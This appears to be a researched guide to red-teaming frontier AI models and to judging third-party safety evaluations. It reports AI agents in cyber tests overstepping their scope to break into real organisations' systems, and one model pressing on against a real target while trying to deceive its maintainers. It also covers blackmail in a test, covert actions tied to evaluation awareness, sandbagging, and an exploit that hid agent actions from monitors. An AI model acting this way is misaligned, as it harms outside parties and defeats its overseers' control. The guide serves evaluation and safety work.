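# Red-teaming frontier AI models: how to run and judge third-party evaluations

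## What red-teaming is and what makes it good evidence

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an AI model, or the protections around it, fail. Testers act as opponents. They might try to talk a chatbot into explaining something it should refuse to explain, or give an AI agent a job with a forbidden shortcut and see whether it takes it. The companies that train and release the most capable models (developers) do much of this testing themselves and ask outside organisations (third-party evaluators) to do part of it. They then cite the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. The strength of that evidence depends on details that announcements rarely include.

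### One exercise, from request to report

In an invented example, a developer, Alder, plans to release a new model in five weeks and hires an evaluator, Birch. Alder claims that its safeguards stop a user with no security training from getting working code for breaking into a company's network. Safeguards are everything that limits what a model does for its users, from the training that makes it refuse some requests to the filters, monitors and account bans around it.

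*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) advises identifying the open questions about a model, and the attackers worth worrying about, before choosing a team, because a team of chemists, for example, will not find many problems with a model's election advice. Birch starts by picking a team of two penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their systems), a former fraud investigator and a linguist who works in Indonesian.

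Alder then gives them a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a particular point in its training, with most but not all of the filters running. This is a compromise because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, a version with only some of its protections does not represent the product people will use, while tests on the finished product come after the public has it.

Next, Birch builds a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model during a test. In a bare chat window, the model writes one piece of code and stops. In Birch's harness, it can run the code, read the error message and try again, which is closer to what a determined attacker would set up.

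For four days the model refuses nearly everything. On the fifth, one tester finds a jailbreak, an input that gets the model past its safeguards, and with small changes it works on 31 of Birch's 40 test requests. A jailbreak that works across many different requests is called a universal jailbreak. A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Birch's first grader was a model, and it counted 36 successes. Two of the testers then ran the code in an isolated system and found that it did nothing in five of the answers, which reduced the count to 31.

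Birch sends Alder every prompt and answer, with a severity rating and the reasons for it. Alder retrains a filter. Birch repeats the 40 requests, and this time the jailbreak works on three. (In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the same cycle of testing, fixing, testing again and then deciding about the release.) Alder releases the model and publishes a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. In its one sentence about Birch, Alder reports that an outside evaluator tested the cyber safeguards and that Alder addressed the weaknesses found. Alder could defend that sentence, but it leaves out the three remaining successes and the fact that Birch never tested the released version.

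### Three questions a test can ask

Alder's claim was about whether safeguards hold when somebody tries to get past them. Birch could have asked other questions about the same model. One is whether it can write working attack code with the safeguards off. Another is whether, when given a routine network maintenance job that doesn't mention attacking anything, it ever breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish.

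*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are its behavioural tendencies. The ability to write code that breaks into a system is a capability, while a habit of breaking in unasked is a propensity. A model may therefore be able to instruct somebody in building a bioweapon and still decline to.

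A model can also be inclined to take harmful actions that it is not capable of carrying out. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated access to powerful tools and then applied pressure, such as a shortage of resources. The models frequently chose the high-risk tools, although they could not have carried out such actions unaided. A reassuring result on either capability or propensity is therefore no evidence about the other.

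Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, says developers usually justified releasing a model by arguing that it could not do anything dangerous, and supported this with low scores on evaluations such as biology tests. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted in the same article that such arguments would fail within a year. They have at least become hard to make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers' own evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work, and attacking them is the obvious way to check.

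Propensity is the least settled of these. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts claims into capability, safeguard performance and comparisons between models, and says in a footnote that propensity needs more work. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing code, has a chapter on propensities, but it contains only one assessment, on honesty.

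A test can create the behaviour it is meant to detect. Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed a plan to switch the model off and an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the alternatives. If a model wanted to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that he was on a plane. The result shows what the model can do when its other options are removed, but not how often anything similar would happen in an ordinary office.

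### What red-teaming is not

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of scored tasks, while a red team can change course as it learns. Birch's tester found the jailbreak on day five partly because of what the team had learned in the first four days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this ability to adapt to the system being tested as red-teaming's main advantage over benchmarks. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) adds that red teams imitate real attacks on a whole product, whereas safety benchmarks tend to test the model alone.

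Two red teams with different members, tools and deadlines will find different things, so their numbers aren't comparable in the way two benchmark scores are (or should be). Red-teaming and benchmarking also inform each other. For example, red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, and Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI then built repeatable evaluations around that discovery.

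*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor at Alder would use Birch's report as one piece of evidence among many, and would also want to know whether the filter that Birch attacked runs on every product and who decided that three successes in forty were acceptable.

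*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older warning from security research that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses.

### Who does the testing

Birch could be a government body, a non-profit or a company. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, and OpenAI reports that it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. METR is one of the oldest non-profits that do this work. Beth Barnes founded it as ARC Evals in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, in part because she felt a neutral third party should be developing such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Commercial testers include the security company Irregular, whose assessment of GPT-5 is one of the examples in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*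 (2025).

Academic groups contribute too. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) can compromise a model's safety even when the customer intends no harm. Crowds can also red-team models, whether they are paid online or recruited at a public event such as DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Rival developers sometimes test each other's models, as when OpenAI ran its own jailbreaking evaluations on Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's. NPR reports that Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026.

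### How the practice came to AI

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. By the 1960s the US armed forces had a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour, against a blue team representing the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from them. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. That same year, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which crowdworkers attacked the company's language models, and they released all 38,961 attacks.

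According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023, a US executive order defined red-teaming as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system.

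That definition leaves almost everything open, and Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how people were applying it. They compared six exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no common scope, no agreement on who should do the testing and no standard for reporting it. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found. Testers with little time tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problems, and none ended in a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI verged on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much.

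They still saw some value in the practice. In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They wanted organisers to state publicly which version of the model the team tested, which kind of attacker it simulated, who was on the team, what they could use, and who gets to see the results.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They conclude that most exercises consist of gathering some critical thinkers, giving them access to a system, inviting them to elicit bad behaviour and analysing the results. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, because failures often start there. People with that background told them that prompting a chatbot leaves out much of what the older fields had learned.

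The paper by Ahmad and colleagues came out ten months after the one from Carnegie Mellon and answers some of the criticism. It sets out steps for a campaign and admits that findings go out of date as the product changes, that the work is expensive, and that people need to know more to judge the answers of more capable models. It is also a developer's account of its own practice. The scope of the term also kept changing. Ahmad and colleagues count it as red-teaming when scientists assess how well a model develops biology protocols. A year later OpenAI called similar work "subject-matter expert probing" and distinguished it from red-teaming, which it said stress-tests specific safeguards, so anyone who reads "external red-teaming" in a system card still has to find out what the testers did.

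### What a failure proves, and what a clean result proves

Birch's jailbreak proves that at least one input gets that checkpoint past those safeguards, and anybody with access to both can repeat it. Further testing can't change the fact that the input worked. The proof depends on the grader being right, which is why the five answers with dead code mattered, and it doesn't establish how likely a real attacker is to find the same input.

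If Birch had found nothing, that would not have shown that no input works. Birch would have tried a few thousand inputs, while the claim covers everything that anyone could type, in any language and over any number of turns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, because flaws frequently escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower limit on the worst that the model could do.

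Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains how test results should change our belief that a model can produce a particular harmful output. If testers get the output and can reproduce it, our belief should increase sharply, by an amount that depends on how often their procedure raises false alarms. If they don't get it, and the output would be rare in any case, our belief should hardly change, because they would probably have seen nothing whether or not the model can produce it. But Kaur notes that for a harm that would appear in about one response in a hundred, a few hundred prompts that don't produce it are real evidence that the rate is lower.

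A clean result is worth about as much as the search behind it. Four criteria help judge that search. Diversity means that the tests covered many kinds of harm, attack, language and product, and that the testers did not all think alike. Reliability means that a second team, or the same team a week later, would get much the same result and grade it the same way. Independence means that the evaluator could choose its methods and report bad news without being penalized. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, describes a contrasting practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Transparency means that the published account describes the claim, access, methods, failures and gaps in enough detail for an outsider to disagree with the conclusion.

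Birch does fairly well on diversity because it had a mixed team and used a second language. Running the code by hand made its count more reliable, though nobody repeated the search. Its independence is weaker because Alder paid for the work and chose the checkpoint. Alder's one sentence fails outright on transparency.

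## Setting up the test: the claim, the attacker and the containment

In the invented example, Birch, the evaluator, has to agree with Alder, the developer, on which claim to test before it builds anything. Alder might want to publish the claim that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network, that the model is no better at break-ins than the last one, or that its safeguards stop customers from using it for break-ins. Each claim needs a different harness, and a harness that suits one can produce a false result for another.

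### The claim decides the harness

To test a claim about capability, OpenAI recommends the strongest set-up that a capable user could credibly put together, with the tools, memory and budget such a user would have. Evaluators use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's best performance. If Birch does it badly, Alder's first sentence may look true only because the harness was poor. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction, which condenses a long record of work so that the model can still see the important parts. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model.

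A score can also be too high. If Birch adjusts its prompts on the same tasks it later scores, the model will do well, as a student would after practising on the actual exam paper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the tasks it uses to adjust prompts separate from the tasks it scores, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Alder's second sentence compares two models, so everything except the model has to stay the same. The evaluator must use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either one shared harness or a set of harnesses that it fixed beforehand. If Birch spends three weeks tuning a harness for the new model but reuses last year's score for the old one, some of the difference in scores will come from the tuning. OpenAI's example of a comparison done properly is METR's time horizon, which estimates how long a task (in human working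 time) a model can complete at a given reliability. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up.

A fair comparison still doesn't measure the most that either model can do, because the shared harness may suit neither. It may also suit one better than the other. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding agent, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness. A rival whose model is in the comparison might reasonably ask for a second harness.

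Alder's claim is about safeguards, so the harness should produce the strongest attack that the attacker in question could credibly mount. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, they built a custom harness that carried their universal jailbreak from one turn to the next. If they had just typed prompts by hand and found nothing, the result would have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompting. OpenAI warns, though, that a team with far more resources than the real attacker can make a weakness look worse than it is.

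Leaving the safeguards on during a capability test mixes up two of these claims. A model that refuses half the tasks will score badly, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it lacked the ability or refused.

### Turning a policy into a requirement

Alder's usage policy probably forbids customers to use the model for cyberattacks. That is a rule for customers, so no test of the model can refute it. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, sets out five steps for developers, and the first is to turn such a rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. A successful attack is then evidence that the safeguards don't meet the requirement. AISI adds that the requirement should name the attackers it covers and the assumptions behind it.

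Next, the developer lists the safeguards that will run in the finished product. Some, such as filters, stop harmful behaviour by users who already have access. Others keep dangerous people from getting access, and a third group keeps the other safeguards working over time. Birch can use the list to see what a test leaves out. For example, if Birch attacks the filters from an account that Alder has agreed not to ban, the result doesn't show whether the bans work.

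In the third step, the developer gathers evidence, which can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to produce some of this evidence or to assess the developer's. In the fourth step, the developer plans how to test again, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, the developer writes an argument that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it, shows it to outsiders for criticism, and ideally publishes a version with the sensitive parts removed.

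This procedure makes a claim checkable, but the developer still chooses the requirement and can pass easily by setting a low one. At least in biology, there is no common standard to hold developers to. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a field with no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare between models.

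The requirement should also be set before the results exist. In its early work, AISI wrote down its methods, its scoring rules and the kinds of headline statement it expected to make, and reviewed them before it received the model. It called this preregistration, a term from medical and psychological research. AISI's stated reasons were mostly practical, since an evaluator has little time for quality checks once a release is close. A dated plan also makes it harder to adjust the claim afterwards to fit the result.

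### Describing the attacker

How strong the safeguards need to be depends on who is attacking. NIST, the US standards agency, says in draft guidance that misuse risk depends partly on the motives, resources and constraints of the people misusing the model. A threat model describes those people and what they want. AISI has used a minimal version consisting of a threat actor, a harm vector (the route by which the harm comes about) and a target. Birch needs more detail than that to set up a test. Here are two invented attackers Alder might worry about.

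| | The novice in Alder's claim | A criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can install software and follow instructions, but has never attacked a network | Two experienced intruders and a programmer |
| Time | Two weekends | Three months |
| Money | 200 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| Accounts | One, in the novice's own name | Dozens, with replacements after each ban |
| Tools | The chat product and whatever jailbreaks circulate online | Direct programming access, a custom harness and other companies' models |
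| Goal | Working code that gets into a small firm's network | Access to a large company, to sell or to hold for ransom |

The skill row affects who does the testing, or at least how they write their prompts. If the attacker is a novice, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. An expert's questions tend to contain part of the answer. The accounts row determines how much bans matter. A filter that takes ten attempts to beat may be enough against someone with one account but nearly useless against someone with fifty. The goal row determines what the grader counts, which for Alder's novice is only code that runs.

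The hardest question about Alder's claim is in the tools row: whether the attacker can use published jailbreaks. A person with no security training is unlikely to invent a universal jailbreak but may well find one that an expert has posted. If the threat model includes published jailbreaks, Birch should have its penetration testers search for jailbreaks and then give whatever they find to somebody inexperienced. If the threat model excludes them, Alder's claim holds only until the first good jailbreak is published, and Alder should state that assumption next to the claim.

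### What a success costs

With an AI agent, much of an attacker's time and money goes into tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI tested models on a cyber range with different token budgets, and OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so AISI could not determine the limit of the models' ability from these tests.

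A score from the 10-million-token runs would therefore be fair for an attacker who stops there but too low for one who can use more tokens. In such cases, OpenAI advises reporting the score as performance under that harness and budget, and calling it a lower bound.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still be practical. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs 50 dollars. An attacker needs 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 attempts on average, so each success costs about 2,500 dollars. Alder's novice can afford four attempts, which give roughly an 8% chance of at least one success. The criminal group's 50,000 dollars would buy about twenty successes. Alder could call the risk small for the novice but not for the criminal group, even though the model's success rate is the same for both.

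A larger budget for each attempt can make the attack cheaper overall. If spending 100 dollars an attempt instead of 50 raised the success rate from 2% to 10%, the average cost of a success would fall from 2,500 dollars to 1,000. An evaluator who tested only at 50 dollars would have overestimated the cost of an attack by a factor of two and a half.

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, that a failure costs the attacker only money, and that the attacker can recognise a success. Success is easy to recognise in many cyber tasks, because the code either gains access or doesn't. Somebody trying to produce a toxin might need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether one answer was right, so a model that is right 2% of the time is much less useful to them. Bans also make repeated attempts slower and more expensive, because the attacker has to set up new accounts. AISI's *Making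 safeguard evaluations actionable* extends this reasoning in an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), which uses red-team results to estimate how much safeguards slow or discourage misuse.

### When the test reaches the outside world

To find out what an attacker could do with a model, evaluators often switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and set it a hard target. If the model can also reach the internet, the test may harm people who have no part in it. This happened several times in 2026, so the set-up now has to include containment as well as the claim and the threat model.

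On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the testing company Irregular, was connected, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

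Neither company knew the connection was open, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and notified Irregular and the organisations four days later.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, while assembling transcripts for METR to review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident Anthropic had reported to him, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it. The January incident went undetected for longer, about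 seven months.

Irregular also tested models for other developers, with similar results. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose models compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. Meta did not confirm a press report that the model also altered that company's internal environment.

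Google's case dates from May but was the last to become public. In September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of them had the same name as the fictional company Gemini was supposed to target. A real company also shared the fictional target's name in one of Anthropic's incidents.

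According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. Outsiders would need the transcripts to check this. Google also said that it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. That is hard to accept, because other developers were using the same evaluator and could have learned from an earlier warning. Irregular said that it told all the affected developers in late July and has since fixed every known issue on its side.

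An outside evaluator can add a layer of protection, but only if somebody checks the network. Here a mistake at one supplier affected tests for four developers, and in Anthropic's case, at least, neither side had verified the other's setup.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do without them. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

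AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. Some of the task prompts were also faulty and led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope. AISI doesn't treat this as a full explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed.

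METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. However, Anthropic's experience shows that an initial scan is limited evidence.

### How far instructions can be trusted

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In July, it thought Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. If that were right, better prompts would solve much of the problem.

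By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes. An older model, Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, but it carried on in most of the replays. Anthropic now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had pursued the task recklessly.

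The AISI incident led to a similar finding. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) covers follow-up analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A written scope is therefore worth having and helps a lot with some models, but an evaluator doesn't yet know whether a new model is one of them.

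### What to show before a run starts

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI announced overlapping changes of its own. Together, these practices and changes suggest what Birch should be able to show Alder before testing starts.

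Birch should begin with the network. By default the test environment has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Anthropic wants evaluators to verify this before every evaluation, so Birch might keep a dated record of its attempts to connect to outside addresses from inside the environment, all of which should fail. Anthropic also recommends telling the model under test to look for ways out, and to stop and report if it finds one. This should happen under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. AISI now requires its own staff to justify internet access each time a test needs it. The keys that give access to the model belong outside the environment. Human attackers also target these keys, and in March 2026 someone stole one from METR, though it worked only for public models.

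The next step is to write the scope, which lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic recommends phrasing the scope as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements about the environment. A statement can be false, as happened in Irregular's tests, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake. Birch should also confirm that the task is solvable within the scope and check that its fictional companies don't share names with real ones.

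Live monitoring means that a program or a person follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. Monitoring the reasoning alone is not enough. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught all the behaviours. Birch can check its own monitor by staging a harmless breach of the scope and timing how long the alert takes.

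Anthropic wants the monitor to end the exercise and alert a human as soon as a model leaves the scope. This is important in long runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, some of it presumably while staff were asleep. A stop procedure should therefore assign someone to every hour of the run, give that person authority to shut everything down, and specify who will contact any outside organisation the model has reached.

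These limits can lower the score, because an agent that cannot download a tool may fail at something a real attacker with that tool would manage. Birch can reduce the problem by copying the likely tools into the environment beforehand, but it won't think of all of them. If the model still fails, Birch has shown only that it failed without internet access, and Alder's claim has to include that condition.

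## What evaluators need to see, and for how long

Suppose Birch asks Alder's public chat product for code that breaks into a company's network, and gets a short refusal. The model may have refused because of its training, or a filter may have stopped the request before it reached the model. Birch can't tell which from the outside. The difference matters because, if the model would have written the code without the filter, an attacker only has to get past the filter.

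Alder can help by switching the filters off. If the model still refuses, its training accounts for some of the refusals. To find out whether the model could write the code at all, Birch needs a helpful-only version, one that Alder has not trained to refuse. If this version writes code that doesn't run, it either lacks the skill or is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer (also called a chain of thought), might contain a remark that the request looks like a test and that a broken answer would be safer. If it doesn't, Birch could examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs that it had recognised a test. If Birch finds such signs, it needs the training records to learn where the habit came from and whether Alder could fix it by removing one bad dataset.

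### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can give an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
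|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, the filters' responses | Reading and changing the model's internals, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions and tools, a list of safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, run settings, the methods of internal tests | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
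| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator can prove that a jailbreak works and can compare the model with and without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think testing at this level will probably find only obvious weaknesses and can offer no more than basic assurance. They call this level "black-box", though it includes more access than the term usually implies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says deeper access should include reasoning traces and versions with reduced safeguards, while the taxonomy puts both at the lowest level. A system card that mentions "black-box testing" could therefore mean that evaluators had only a chat window or that they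 had much more access.

AL2 adds fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses and so gives a better upper estimate of what the model can do. It also adds log-probabilities, which let an evaluator calculate how likely the model was to write something else. Suppose the model would begin to comply with one harmful request once in 1,000 attempts. If Birch sends the request 500 times, it has a 61% chance of seeing only refusals (0.999^500). With log-probabilities, Birch could estimate the chance of a compliant opening from far fewer attempts. An answer that begins by complying can still be useless, but Birch would know which requests to test further.

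At AL3, the evaluator can alter the model's internal state and watch what happens. Researchers have used such methods on open models, which anyone can download, to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The case for AL3 is therefore good, but the evidence comes from open models.

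The security risk rises with each level. Even at AL1, a dishonest evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a real attack. At AL2, log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and leaked fine-tuning data could help attackers. At AL3, an evaluator might be able to reconstruct some of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators access through an interface. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible today, partly because developers have already provided parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and documented weaknesses.

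Information about the system around a model can be as useful to evaluators as access to the model itself. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. A tester with only a chat window would have had little chance of finding it.

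### Days or weeks

Every level in the taxonomy includes at least 20 business days of access, the period that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had far less time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their access did not reach even AL1, regardless of what else Anthropic gave them.

Some evaluators get no access before release. They have to test the commercial product with its safeguards on, and limits on use may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics. With one to three weeks before release, a team can run public benchmarks and its existing attacks, but it usually can't design a new test or repeat one that broke. Twenty business days leave room for both. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given more, though OpenAI has since agreed to have six people from Apollo work inside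 the company for four months. (Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) covers a dispute over how much they will see.)

Giving evaluators more time can have drawbacks. Staff have to supervise them, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the version tested no longer resembles the one released. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapidly rising computing costs are also putting pressure on evaluators.

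Extra time and deeper access can replace each other only up to a point. Log-probabilities help a hurried team by reducing the number of samples it needs, but a thousand pages of documentation won't help a team that has five days. Another month of prompting also won't reliably find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Backdoors show the problem most clearly. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so an evaluator who tried a million at random would have roughly a 1 in 141 million chance of finding the right one. Real weaknesses are rarely so well hidden, but there are also far more than 141 trillion possible prompts. Casper and colleagues made the general case in a 2024 paper to which Apollo Research contributed. Apollo's introduction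 to it, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argues that evaluators should establish both what a model does and why, and that looking inside the model gives greater confidence in a claim of safety.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds a newer reason, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about being in an evaluation from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only o3's answers could have underestimated its misbehaviour by almost half, and could not have run this experiment to find out.

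A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so reading its reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to get access to a model's activations by default whenever they reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants outside evaluators to have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

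These results strongly suggest that black-box tests can mislead, but they give less reason to trust white-box tests. Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, concluded that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. Redwood Research disputes the reasoning behind such conclusions, arguing that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games (exercises in which testers search for a planted flaw) strongly support the assumption that Anthropic's tests would have caught such propensities.

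### Looking back through training

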